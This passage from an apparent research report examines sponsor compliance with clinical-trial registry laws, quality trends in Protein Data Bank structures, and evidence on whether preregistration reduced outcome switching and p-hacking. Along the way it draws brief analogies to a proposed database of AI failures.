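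## Do sponsors obey? Audits of trial registries

Version numbers and rerun counts are useful only if companies deposit their failures. Clinical trials offer the best evidence on whether a legal duty makes people deposit, because anyone can compare the registry's list of trials with the results posted there. In the United States, sponsors are much better at registering trials than at reporting the results.

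### Five duties under one law

DeVito and Goldacre (2021), in *Evaluation of compliance with legal requirements under the FDA Amendments Act 2007*, downloaded the whole of ClinicalTrials.gov on 18 January 2021. They identified 27,645 trials that the 2017 regulation covered and measured how often sponsors met five of its requirements:

| Duty | Trials it applied to | Share that complied |
|---|---|---|
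| Register within 21 days of the first participant joining | 27,645 | 88.4% |
| Confirm each year that the record is accurate | 16,709 | 75.6% |
| Request any delay before the results are due | 1,354 | 66.0% |
| Post results within a year of collecting the main data | 8,863 | 39.5% |
| Include the protocol and statistical plan with posted results | 5,449 | 99.1% |

Half of the late registrations missed the 21-day limit by more than 111 days, and a quarter missed it by about a year or more. DeVito and Goldacre drew their sample from the registry, so they could not count unregistered trials. The true rate of registration must therefore be somewhat lower than 88.4%.

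The Declaration of Helsinki, the main ethical code for medical research, is stricter than the law. Since 2008 it has called for registration before a trial starts, as the medical editors do. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* argues that this standard matters whatever the law requires. At least 3,216 of DeVito and Goldacre's trials (11.6%) did not meet the standard, because their sponsors registered them more than 21 days after the first participant joined. The true number is probably higher, since this count excludes any trials registered late but within the 21 days.

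Results tables take more work than a registration form, which probably explains part of the gap in compliance between the two. It can't explain all of it, because for a quarter of the trials sponsors failed to confirm on time that the record was still accurate, even though doing so takes very little work.

### How many results arrive

Anderson, Chiswell and colleagues (2015) published the first large audit, *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov*. They used an algorithm to pick out 13,327 trials that ended between January 2008 and August 2012 and were "highly likely" to fall under the 2007 law. Sponsors posted results within a year for 13.4% of them.

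That figure is too low, because the algorithm included many exempt trials. Anderson and colleagues reviewed a sample and judged that 45% of the industry-funded trials were not required to report, compared with 6% of those funded by NIH. The on-time rate for industry was 17%. If none of the exempt trials reported on time, the rate among industry trials that were required to report would be about 31%.

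The 2017 regulation made covered trials much easier to identify from the registry's fields. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) used those fields to find every trial with results due by 16 September 2019. It excluded 666 trials with an approved delay and any whose status was unclear. Of the remaining 4,209, sponsors had reported 1,722 on time and 964 late. The median time from completion to results was 424 days, 59 days over the limit. The share reported on time had not improved since July 2018.

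The newest national figure comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the law. In April 2026 the agency announced that 29.6% of the studies highly likely to be covered by it had no results on the registry (FDA, 2026).

| Audit | Trials due | Results within a year | Results at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues, September 2013 | 13,327 | 13.4% | 38.3% |
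| DeVito and colleagues, September 2019 | 4,209 | 40.9% | 63.8% |
| DeVito and Goldacre, January 2021 | 8,863 | 39.5% | 68.8% |
| FDA, 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | 70.4% |

It is unclear how much of the rise between the first two audits is real, because the first included many exempt trials. The last two rows suggest little progress in five years, although FDA did not publish its method or the period it covered.

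The audits from 2019 and 2021 also leave out trials that ended before the regulation took effect. A federal judge later ruled that sponsors must report results for some of these trials, going back to 2007. In *Judge Rules Unreported Clinical Trial Data Must Be Made Public*, Schleunes put the number of affected trials at more than 1,000.

European sponsors did about as badly. EU rules require sponsors to report results within 12 months for all trials of medicines conducted in the EU since 2004. A 2018 audit of the EU register, cited by DeVito and colleagues and co-written by some of them, found 49.5% compliance.

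A reporting law seems to improve reporting even when it is poorly enforced. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found 1,468 completed trials without results on the registry in October 2020, only four of which were legally required to have results posted there. The universities had posted results for about one trial in ten, far below the rate for trials covered by the US law. British researchers reporting elsewhere, such as in journals, may explain part of the difference.

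### Companies, universities and the missing third

Companies usually obey more often than universities. In the audit by Anderson and colleagues, the on-time rates were 17% for industry, 8.1% for NIH-funded trials and 5.7% for trials with other academic or government funding, according to Medical Xpress (2015). In the 2019 audit, the rates were 50% for industry sponsors, 34% for non-industry sponsors and 31% for the US government, according to Fierce Biotech. In 2021, companies registered 92% of their trials on time, compared with 86% for other sponsors. Companies reported results on time for 45% of their trials, compared with 35% for other sponsors.

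A sponsor's experience matters even more. In 2021, sponsors with at least 988 registered trials posted 66.5% of their results on time, compared with 19.4% for sponsors with 11 or fewer. A large drug company has staff who file results every month, while a doctor running a first trial may not know that results must be posted.

FDA commissioner Marty Makary accuses companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". Wicks and Clissold (2026), who are lawyers in this field, disagree in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. In their experience, most failures to report come from missed deadlines, staff turnover or confusion over who is responsible. Sometimes the sponsor no longer exists.

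The timing of sponsors' requests for delays supports the lawyers' explanation, which is disorganisation. A third of the requests came after the results were due, a median of 72 days late. A sponsor that wanted to hide its results would have good reason to ask on time, because a delay would let it hide them legally. But disorganisation may not be the only cause. DeVito and colleagues found that overdue trials were more likely to stay unreported if a company had sponsored them. Some companies may have decided not to report, although others may have closed.

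### Warning letters without fines

According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, inflation adjustments have raised the maximum fine from $10,000 to $15,107 a day, or about $5.5 million a year for a single trial. The government can also withhold grants, seek a court order or prosecute.

The FDA normally starts with a "pre-notice", a letter asking the sponsor to correct a possible violation. If that fails, it can issue a formal notice of noncompliance, and a sponsor that does not act within 30 days may be fined. Wicks and Clissold counted 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. By contrast, DeVito and colleagues found 2,487 trials in breach of the law by September 2019. They estimated that strict enforcement could have raised over $4 billion in fines by then.

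FDA does not appear to have fined anyone by late 2026. As of July, its page *ClinicalTrials.gov - Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* listed the eight formal notices and no penalty for any of them. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the agency sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October. These may be only pre-notices, since the one to Duchesnay, about a trial of a nausea drug in pregnant adolescents, refers to "potential noncompliance".

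The lack of fines is partly deliberate. FDA told DeVito and colleagues in 2018 that it aimed for voluntary compliance and concentrated on higher-risk trials or sponsors with a history of violations. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a campaign group, later petitioned FDA to fine offenders and publish its pre-notice letters. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reports that FDA agreed to publish the letters but refused to impose fines, citing its discretion. On 30 March 2026, FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials.

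NIH has been slow to use its power over grants. In 2022 government auditors concluded that it had not made sure all the trials it funded met the reporting rules. It has since sent over 300 letters of potential noncompliance to institutions it funds, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*.

### Public league tables

In 2018 DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre set up a website that names every overdue trial, ranks sponsors and adds up the fines the government could have imposed. The Bennett Institute was still updating the site in November 2026, according to its *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*

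The site has made it easy to see which sponsors disobey, but there is little evidence that it has made them obey much more often. The on-time rate stayed flat during the site's first year and a half. The rate might have fallen without the site, but there is no comparison group of sponsors left off the site to test this.

UAEM has tried using the rankings more directly by contacting sponsors with many overdue trials. It tracked 39 of these sponsors from December 2025 to March 2026. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) reports an average rise in compliance of 2.17%. Some institutions improved notably after the outreach, while others stagnated or declined. Because the average change over three months was so small and there was no control group, the campaign may have had no effect.

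Stanford University had more success with internal reports. It sent department chairs regular figures on their researchers' compliance and created a central office to help with filing. In *2557 Improving ClinicalTrials.gov compliance* (2018), Patton, Basaca and Brown, who worked at Stanford, describe a dramatic turnaround within 17 months. Department chairs have influence over researchers that a public website lacks, and the new office could do some of the work, but the paper doesn't separate the effect of the reports from that of the office.

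### Why protein structures are different

From 2011 to 2013, 99.8% of new crystal structures in the Protein Data Bank came with their experimental data. Part of the contrast with trials arises because overdue trial results can be counted, while the bank's figure leaves out any structure that a laboratory solved but never deposited. Trials would look just as good by a similar measure, since 99.1% of posted results came with the required documents. Among trials with overdue results, only 3.1% had any documents available.

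Timing probably explains much of the remaining difference. A crystallographer must deposit a structure to get a paper published. A trial sponsor registers while it still needs patients and wants to be able to publish in a leading journal. But it doesn't have to report results until a year after the main data are in, when it may already have published its paper or abandoned the drug.

But an early deadline is not enough if nobody checks, as the missing coordinates from papers in *Cell* and *Nature* showed in the 1990s. Checking can work well even after a study has ended. Sponsors submit trial documents with their results, which registry staff review before posting, and almost none of the documents are missing.

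Compliance is harder to explain by timing for studies that FDA orders when it approves a drug, because the company can already sell the product. Yet a 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open*, summarised by RAPS in *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*, found that companies had completed them for nearly nine in ten of the drugs with such orders and had published most of the results. This may be because FDA sets these studies individually and the company still depends on the agency for permission to sell the drug. However, *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) found from FDA records that many such studies of drugs and devices were behind schedule or overdue.

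Industry usually reports trial results more often than other sponsors, but cancer trials are an exception. *Evaluation of Oncology Trial Results Reporting Over a 10-Year Period* found results for 64.0% of NIH-funded trials and 55.8% of industry-funded ones. It links this to NIH's reporting policy, which goes further than the law. Researchers who have spent one grant usually want another, so NIH keeps some power over them after the trial ends. The weak record of NIH-funded trials in the 2015 audit suggests that this power has little effect until the funder uses it.

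Publicly listing missing filings seems to matter less than having someone who checks for them and can withhold something from those who don't file. Overdue trials are on a public list, and about three in ten still have no results, while crystallographers deposit their published structures without any such list.

An AI company would be in much the same position as a trial sponsor that owes results, because it already has its customers when the failure occurs. The largest developers could afford staff to file records, but even the most experienced trial sponsors missed a third of their deadlines. An AI company that failed to file would also be harder to catch. Outsiders know when a trial's results are overdue because the sponsor registered the trial beforehand, whereas an AI failure that nobody deposits may leave no public trace. Requiring companies to register their tests in advance could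 reduce this problem, but failures in ordinary use would still be easy to leave out.

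## Did compulsory deposit improve protein structures?

Crystallographers nearly always deposit the structures they publish, while trial sponsors often miss their deadlines, so structural biology is a better field for studying how deposit affects the research itself. Protein structures improved after deposit became compulsory, but it is much harder to show that deposit was the reason. Laboratory methods improved in the same years, and nobody can score the structures that laboratories never deposited.

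### Scoring 141,154 structures

Brzezinski, Dauter and colleagues (2020), in *On the evolution of the quality of macromolecular models in the PDB*, scored all 141,154 crystal structures that the Protein Data Bank held on 10 December 2019, the oldest of which dated from 1972.

They used five measures, two of which concern how well the structure fits the experimental data. For the first, R-free, a crystallographer sets aside 5–10% of the data, builds the model from the rest and checks how well the model predicts the part set aside. The second is the share of the protein's amino acids that fit the data poorly at their own position. The other three measures concern geometry. One counts atoms that are too close together, and the other two count places where the protein's backbone or side chains bend in ways that real proteins seldom do.

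To combine the measures for a protein, Brzezinski and colleagues calculated three percentile ranks: one for R-free, one for the local fit and one for the three geometry measures together. They averaged the three ranks, then ranked all the averages, so that the worst protein structure in the bank scored 0% and the best 100%. (DNA and RNA structures had a simpler geometry measure and a separate ranking.)

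Old structures do badly in such a ranking, even if they were good for their time. Entry 2RSP, a viral enzyme whose structure one of the paper's authors helped solve in 1990, ranks above only 36% of the proteins now in the bank. But it ranked above 69% of the 416 entries that came before it, and above 75% of the earlier entries with similar resolution (sharpness of the data).

The average new protein structure was better than 58.7% of earlier structures of similar resolution, compared with the roughly 50% expected if quality had never changed.

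Brzezinski and colleagues found that the quality of structures in the Protein Data Bank improved rapidly in the bank's first two decades, stalled or even fell for several years around 2007, and then improved strongly over the last ten years of their data.

The early rise is less certain than the recent one. About one entry in eight lacked at least one of the measures, and R-free did not exist until 1992, so Brzezinski and colleagues estimated the missing values from the other measures and the year of deposit. They tested this method by deleting known values at random and estimating them, whereas the real gaps are concentrated in old entries. The trend looked almost the same when they left out entries with estimated values, but this removed most of the structures from before 1992.

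These dates fit the history of the deposit rules only loosely. Quality seems to have risen in the 1970s and 1980s, when deposit was mostly voluntary, and it stalled in the 2000s, when almost every major journal required coordinates. The later improvement began soon after the 2008 rule on experimental data, but that rule affected only the roughly 6% of new crystal structures that still came without their data. These may have been the weakest structures, but even large improvements among them would not change the average much.

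### Prestigious journals and unpublished structures

In 2007 Brown and Ramaswamy showed that the most prestigious journals published worse structures than average. Brzezinski and colleagues found the same pattern across the Protein Data Bank's full history. Among journals with more than 1,000 structures, *Biochemical Journal*, *FEBS Journal* and *Nature Chemical Biology* ranked highest for quality, and *Cell*, *EMBO Journal* and *Nature Structural & Molecular Biology* ranked lowest. The average structure in each of the bottom three was slightly worse than the typical earlier structure of similar resolution.

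Twenty years before the study, journals with more citations per paper tended to publish poorer structures, but by 2018 there was no correlation. *Science* and *Nature* improved more than any other large journal in the last decade.

Structures without a paper beat 61.4% of their predecessors on average, compared with 58.0% for published ones. Many came from structural genomics centres, which are publicly funded to solve large numbers of proteins and often don't write them up. Their structures averaged 63.7%, even though some of the centres had to deposit within four weeks of finishing. The centres tend to choose smaller and simpler proteins, which may explain part of their advantage. Still, there is no sign here that requiring deposit of unpublished work fills a database with poor records.

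### Validation reports

The Protein Data Bank gives depositors a similar score. When a scientist uploads a structure, the software produces a preliminary validation report, and the scientist can correct the structure before completing the deposit. After staff check the entry, the bank issues an official report, which the scientist can send to a journal and which becomes public along with the structure. Scientists can also run the same checks on a separate website before they deposit anything.

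A summary near the start of the report shows each main measure as a slider from red (poor) to blue (good). Gore and colleagues describe two marks on each slider. One shows how the structure ranks against the whole bank, which helps a biologist decide whether it is good enough to use. The other shows how a crystal structure ranks against those of similar resolution, which helps a referee decide whether the authors did a good job with the data they had. Later pages list individual problems, down to single building blocks, because a structure with a good overall score can still have a bad error in the part of the protein that matters.

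Crystallographers use software that adjusts a model until certain numbers look good, so those numbers are poor evidence of quality. The sliders therefore mostly use measures that the software does not normally adjust directly. The bank also recalculates some of the depositor's figures from the data, which helps catch a wrong file or a mistake in reading it.

Several measures judge a structure's quality better than one. *Worldwide Protein Data Bank validation information* (Smart, Horský and colleagues, 2018) compares two structures of the same bacterial enzyme, 2DE2 and 2DE4. Both have a resolution of 1.8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and an R-free of 0.20, so they look equally good by the traditional measures. But they differ considerably in backbone angles, atomic clashes and local fit. The bank's European website therefore ranks structures of the same protein using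 a type of average that a single bad score pulls down sharply.

By 2018 the journals asking authors for the reports included *Nature*, *Cell*, *Molecular Cell*, *Structure*, *eLife*, *FEBS Journal*, the *Journal of Biological Chemistry*, the *Journal of Immunology*, *Angewandte Chemie* and two sections of *Acta Crystallographica*.

People who work for the Protein Data Bank believe its validation reports have helped. Gore and colleagues state that geometry scores for proteins improved over the decade to 2017, and Smart and colleagues credit the reports with improving data quality at the time of deposit. This is plausible, since a depositor who sees a poor score has a reason and a chance to fix the problem. But quality had already been rising for several years when the bank began to require automatic validation of crystal structures in 2013, so the reports may have sped up the improvement but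 can't have started it.

*FEBS Journal* ranked highly in 2007, but validation reports may not be the reason. It was one of the first journals to ask for them, and Brzezinski and colleagues, whose paper appeared in *FEBS Journal*, suggest that this explains its rank. However, they also found that the journal had been near the top for most of its history. It may have attracted careful crystallographers, or its editors may have asked for reports because they already cared about quality.

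### How to separate the causes

Brzezinski and colleagues say the improvement probably also came from stronger X-ray sources, better data collection, faster computers, better software and better crystal-growing methods. Training may have improved too. They include stricter validation standards among the causes but don't try to measure how much they contributed.

Comparing structures of similar resolution removes some of the effect of better X-ray equipment, because much of the benefit of a stronger beam is higher resolution. It doesn't remove the effect of better software, which researchers could estimate by running old experimental data through modern programs, as PDB_REDO already does, and seeing how much of the gap in quality between old and new structures disappears.

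For the validation reports, the most useful comparison would be between journals. The *Journal of Biological Chemistry* made the reports compulsory in 2012, and others followed at different times or not at all, while new software and X-ray sources reached authors in all of these journals. If structures in each journal improved just after it adopted the rule, and by more than structures elsewhere in the same months, the rule would be the likely cause. However, careless authors might move to journals without the rule, making it look more effective than it was. Also, since 2013 the bank has validated every new crystal structure whatever the journal, so for later years the comparison could measure only the added effect of sending the report to editors and referees.

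The 2008 rule on experimental data also allows a comparison between methods, because it affected a much larger share of NMR structures than of crystal structures. If openness makes scientists more careful, the geometry of NMR structures should have improved faster than that of crystal structures just after February 2008. Brzezinski and colleagues left out NMR structures because their quality is hard to estimate. Geometry scores would be available for both methods, but fit to the experimental data is a better sign of care, and in 2017 the bank was still developing ways to measure that fit for NMR.

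None of these comparisons would show the overall effect of compulsory deposit. To measure that, researchers would need to know the quality of undeposited structures, which they can't calculate without the coordinates. An AI failure database could avoid this problem by requiring deposit from some companies or products before others, provided researchers assessed the quality of failure investigations in both groups from the start.

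### The race to be first

Deposit did reveal one cause of poor structures. In *Race to the Bottom*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) used the Protein Data Bank's records to test whether competition makes scientists rush.

Scientists have good reason to fear coming second. Earlier work by the same economists found that projects that lost a race were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal, and their papers received 21% fewer citations (Kellogg Insight, 2025). A scientist who spends another two months improving a structure therefore risks coming second and losing some of the credit for it.

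Hill and Stein studied 20,434 crystal structures, each the first of its protein. They estimated each protein's "potential" by predicting how often other papers would cite its structure. The predictions used only facts a scientist could know beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. These predictions explained about 18% of the variation in actual citations, which is too little to judge one project but enough to compare large groups of projects.

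The study measured quality by resolution, R-free and the share of abnormal backbone angles, and speed by the time from X-ray data collection to deposit. This time excludes the months or years that growing crystals may take, so the results for speed are less reliable than those for quality.

Important proteins attracted more competition. Proteins at the 10th percentile of potential had about a 6% chance of being in a documented race, and the chance was about 4 percentage points higher for those at the 90th percentile. Hill and Stein counted a race only if the losing team had already deposited its structure when the winner's became public, so the true number of races is probably higher.

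The structures of important proteins were also worse. The table compares high-potential and low-potential proteins based on Hill and Stein's estimates. A standard deviation is a common measure of how spread out scores are.

| Who solved the structures | Time from X-ray data to deposit | Quality, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| University and company laboratories | 2.5 months shorter | 0.7 lower |
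| The same laboratories, comparing each senior scientist's own projects | 1.5 months shorter (could be chance) | 0.5 lower |
| Structural genomics centres | 2 months longer | 0.3 lower |
| Gap between the laboratories and the centres | 4 months | 0.4 |

One objection is that important proteins may be harder to solve. When Hill and Stein adjusted for protein size, which strongly predicts quality, the 0.7 fell by only about a tenth. But proteins of equal size can still differ in difficulty.

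The structural genomics centres help separate the effect of competition from that of difficulty. Their scientists have less reason to race, since the centres publish only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories. If important proteins were simply harder, their structures should be worse by the same amount at the centres as at other laboratories. They were worse at the centres too, but by much less. Hill and Stein therefore attribute only the extra 0.4 at other laboratories to competition. They regard this as a lower bound, because scientists at the centres may race a little too. But the estimate could be too high if the important proteins studied by other laboratories are harder than those studied by the centres, though the two groups did equally well on unimportant ones.

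A survey experiment by Hill and Stein supports the same explanation. They asked structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results, telling some that a rival was almost certainly working on the same thing and others that probably nobody was. Among the 309 who answered, those told of a rival expected the project to take 11 months, compared with 17 months for the others. They also planned slightly fewer checks, such as repeating the main experiments, but the difference was only 3.4%. Scientists may not like to admit that they would skip checks, and about nine in ten of those invited did not complete the survey.

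The loss of quality can make a structure unsuitable for drug design. By one rule of thumb, chemists need a resolution of 2.5 ångströms or better to design a drug from a structure, and about 35% of the university and company structures in the study did not reach it.

Hill and Stein found that other scientists later made up about three quarters of the loss from racing, judging by the best version of each protein that anyone eventually deposited. But a better version took 3.1 years on average to appear, and improving a structure usually means growing new crystals and starting again. At about $120,000 per structure, Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost $2.3–6.6 billion since 1971, or $1.5–8.8 billion with other assumptions about the price. The lower figures seem more believable, because the upper ones count every repeated structure, including those no better than the first,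 and a laboratory may have other reasons to solve a protein again, such as seeing how a drug binds to it.

The bank's rules did little to prevent this rushing. Most structures in the study date from after the main journals made deposit compulsory, and researchers still rushed them. Journals gave the most credit to whoever finished first, and deposit did not change that. The study covers 1993 to 2018 as a whole, so the effect may be weaker now, as the improvement at *Science* and *Nature* suggests.

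Crystallographers once dealt with the problem more directly. If a laboratory announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, others usually left that protein alone. This custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer. More recently, *eLife* and *PLOS Biology* have promised not to penalise a paper because a rival published first.

### Scores and dates for AI failures

The idea behind R-free could help test explanations of AI failures. Suppose a customer-service agent has wrongly issued 200 refunds, and the developer blames a badly worded instruction. The database could withhold 20 of the logs while the developer works out the cause. If changing the instruction prevents the failure in the other 180 cases but not in these 20, the explanation is probably wrong or incomplete. This would work only for failures that happen many times, and only if someone other than the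 developer chose which logs to withhold.

A database could also rank failure records on simpler measures, such as how much of the log is present and how many times the depositor reran the case. It should avoid ranking companies by the number of failures they deposit, since that would reward companies that look for fewer failures.

AI companies compete to release models much as laboratories compete to publish, which tempts them to cut testing short. Requiring them to deposit failures could make the effect of rushing measurable, though it would not remove the temptation. Hill and Stein could study rushing only because the Protein Data Bank asks for the date of the X-ray experiment as well as recording the date of deposit. For an AI failure, the equivalent dates would be when testing of the model began, when the failure first appeared and when the company released the model. With those dates,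 researchers could check whether companies test for less time when a rival is about to release something similar, and whether rushed models fail more often.

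## Did registration change what trials report?

Protein structures improved at the same time as X-ray equipment and software, so the effect of deposit is hard to isolate. Clinical trials allow better comparisons because for years some sponsors registered in advance while others registered late or not at all. If naming a primary outcome in advance stops investigators from picking the best result afterwards, trials registered beforehand should report fewer successes.

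### Heart trials before and after 2000

The most dramatic figures come from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart and circulatory disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published from 2000 on.

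All of the later teams had registered their trials before publishing and none of the earlier ones had, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out tougher comparison treatments as the cause, because a similar share of trials used a placebo in both periods (60% and 64%). Journals' preference for positive results is also an unlikely cause, because nearly all of the institute's large trials get published. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become more involved in designing the trials. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop.

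Their best evidence that registration mattered is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators had been able to present one of those benefits as the main result, the success rate might have stayed at about half.

Later trials also measured serious outcomes more often. By a rough count from Kaplan and Irvin's tables, 14 of the 30 earlier trials had a primary outcome such as death, a heart attack or a stroke, compared with 21 of the 25 later ones. The rest measured things like blood pressure or the width of an artery, which are easier to improve. This shift can explain only a little of the drop in reported benefits, since among the trials with more serious outcomes, 7 of the 14 earlier ones found a benefit, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones.

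A bigger problem is that 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its entry was made before publication, even if that was years after the first patient joined. For many of these trials, the registry entry can't have originally fixed which outcome would be measured.

Very large trials often find no benefit anyway. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* examined 120 of them across medicine, and only 33 had a significant primary result favouring the treatment.

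### Registered and unregistered trials

Comparing trials published at the same time removes most of the problem with dates. *Association between trial registration and positive study findings* (Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues, 2017) examined 1,122 randomised trials published in December 2012. Of the 593 registered trials, 52.1% reported a positive finding, compared with 60.9% of the 529 unregistered trials. After adjustment for size, funding and several design features, registered trials were 13% less likely to report a positive finding, with a plausible range of 2% to 22%.

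Even this modest gap may not come from registration. The gap was almost the same for trials registered on time (13%) and late (12%), although late registration should constrain investigators less. The people who register may simply be more careful. Their trials were also better in other ways, and registration is unlikely to have caused all of these differences. The trials were larger, with a median of 105 participants against 66, and their papers more often explained how they had assigned patients at random. *Prevalence of trial registration varies by study characteristics and risk of bias* also found that trials registered in advance had a lower risk of bias than unregistered trials in every respect it assessed.

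*Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016) compared trials within the same medical reviews. Odutayo and colleagues describe the result as a trend towards larger effects in trials registered late or never.

A newer review, *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy* (2026), found a much bigger difference in trials of exercise after knee replacement. The average benefit was 0.06 standard deviations in the 13 trials registered in advance, 0.67 in the 33 registered late and 0.59 in the 48 that were never registered. In this review, trials registered late did report benefits similar to those of unregistered trials, as we would expect if early commitment is what matters. But 13 trials is very few, and the review combined whatever primary outcome each trial had chosen.

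Smaller comparisons found differences that vary in direction as well as size. The table adds results from *Trial registration of abstracts from the American Society of Anesthesiologists Meetings 2010–2016* on conference abstracts, *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* on acupuncture, and *Brain Association Studies in 2024* on studies linking brain measurements to psychology.

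| Studies | Positive or significant, registered in advance | Positive or significant, other studies |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials, December 2012 | 52.1% of 593 (includes late registration) | 60.9% of 529 |
| Anaesthesiology abstracts | 67% of 222 | 73% of 848 |
| Acupuncture trials | 57.8% of 64 | 51.4% of 105 |
| Brain association studies | 80.8% of 26 | 97.1% of 489 |

The differences for anaesthesiology and acupuncture could be due to chance. In sports science, *The Uptake of Preregistration* (2026) found that preregistered studies supported their hypotheses less often, but the difference was negligible. More than two thirds of the preregistered studies tested a hypothesis they had not registered.

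### Switched outcomes

Trial investigators also depart from their registrations. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in October and November 2015. For each of the 67 trials, they listed the outcomes in a protocol dated before the trial began or, if they couldn't find one, in the registry entry. They then looked for each outcome in the published paper and accepted any change declared there.

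Fifty-eight of the trials (87%) had undeclared discrepancies between planned and reported outcomes. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and they added 365 outcomes, about five per trial, without declaring them as new. Some of these discrepancies are more serious than others. Only 13 trials left out a primary outcome altogether, and a paper on a trial with a dozen secondary outcomes can easily omit one for lack of space.

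Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received, while *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days. All five journals endorsed the reporting guidelines that the papers had breached, and four of them belonged to the editors' committee that had demanded registration.

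Selective reporting seems to have persisted despite registration. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2026) describes an audit that found it in 72 of 82 registered trials (88%) published between 2020 and 2022. The omitted outcomes tended to be negative and the added ones positive, so forgetfulness is an unlikely explanation.

Registration made these switches detectable but did not stop them. Goldacre and colleagues took one to seven hours to check each trial, and journal editors had not been doing this work.

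### Results that barely succeed

Researchers can also look for manipulation without reading each paper. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the treatment makes no difference. By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Some investigators try several analyses and keep the one that gives a significant result, which is called p-hacking. If enough of them do this, too many p-values will fall just below 0.05.

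Adda, Decker and Ottaviani used this idea on trial results in 2020. Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, then tested separately the trials that sponsors had registered by their start date and those registered later. They took 10,120 p-values for primary outcomes from 4,810 drug trials on ClinicalTrials.gov and converted each to a z-score:

z = −Φ⁻¹(p/2)

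Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and a p-value of 0.05 becomes a z-score of 1.96. If nobody selects results, the frequency of z-scores should change smoothly across 1.96.

Among the 1,206 trials registered late, results were 54% more frequent just above the threshold than just below it. The 3,604 trials registered in advance showed no significant jump. Secondary outcomes showed no jump in either group. This is consistent with manipulation, because a drug's approval seldom depends on secondary outcomes, so investigators have less reason to manipulate them.

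Decker and Ottaviani checked whether careful sponsors could explain the difference. The difference remained when they compared trials from the same sponsor and when they adjusted for blinding and independent monitoring. These checks make their evidence stronger than Odutayo and colleagues', although a sponsor may still register its better-run trials earlier. The sample is also unusual, since only 9.5% of eligible trials had posted an exact p-value for a primary outcome.

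Decker and Ottaviani found no sign of manipulation in trials registered in advance, while Goldacre and colleagues found switched outcomes nearly everywhere. One possible reason is that Decker and Ottaviani used results posted on the registry, and Goldacre and colleagues used journal articles. The law requires sponsors to post a result for each registered outcome, but researchers have more freedom to choose which outcomes to report in a journal. The p-value test also misses any switch from a clear failure to a clear success, because neither result is near the significance threshold.

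An earlier study by Fang, Gordon and Humphreys, which Decker and Ottaviani cite, found that journals' registration requirements had no effect on publication bias. Weak enforcement may be part of the reason. In the December 2012 sample, 84 of the 268 trials in journals that endorsed the editors' rules (31%) were still unregistered.

### Trials paid for by the drug's maker

Drug companies often get better results for their own products than other researchers do. This could be because companies test better drugs or choose weaker competitors. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) accounts for both possibilities by comparing trials that tested the same antidepressants and antipsychotics against the same alternatives but had different funders. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor beat Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, and in one of three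 trials with other funding.

Across all the drugs, a drug appeared 0.17 standard deviations more effective when its maker was involved. The average advantage of a drug over the weakest arm of its trial was 0.35, so sponsorship inflated the result by about half. Oostrom then measured how this sponsor effect differed with registration:

| Trials | Sponsor effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Published by 2005 | 0.22 |
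| Published after 2005 | 0.07 |
| Not preregistered | 0.19 |
| Preregistered | About 0 |

The medical editors' rule took effect in 2005. The change after that year is statistically clearer than the difference between preregistered trials and other trials, which is significant only at the 10% level.

Most of the sponsor effect seems to come from trials that companies never published. Oostrom found 163 suitable antidepressant trials that sponsors had registered between 2006 and 2010, but the best available collection of published and unpublished results included only 23% of them. If the missing trials resembled the unpublished ones that Oostrom could find, including them would remove roughly 50% to 90% of the effect. Differences in dose, trial length and patients explained almost none of the effect, though sponsors may have chosen other features that the data don't include.

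The comparison of funders is convincing, but the comparison of periods has some of the same weaknesses as Kaplan and Irvin's. The preregistered trials took place about ten years later on average. The sponsor effect fell gradually, while Congress was requiring sponsors to post results and researchers' attitudes to transparency were changing. Oostrom acknowledges that the effect of registration can't be fully separated from these changes. Registration probably works together with them, since a registry entry lets others see which results to ask for, even though it doesn't force a company to publish.

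### Registration without a plan

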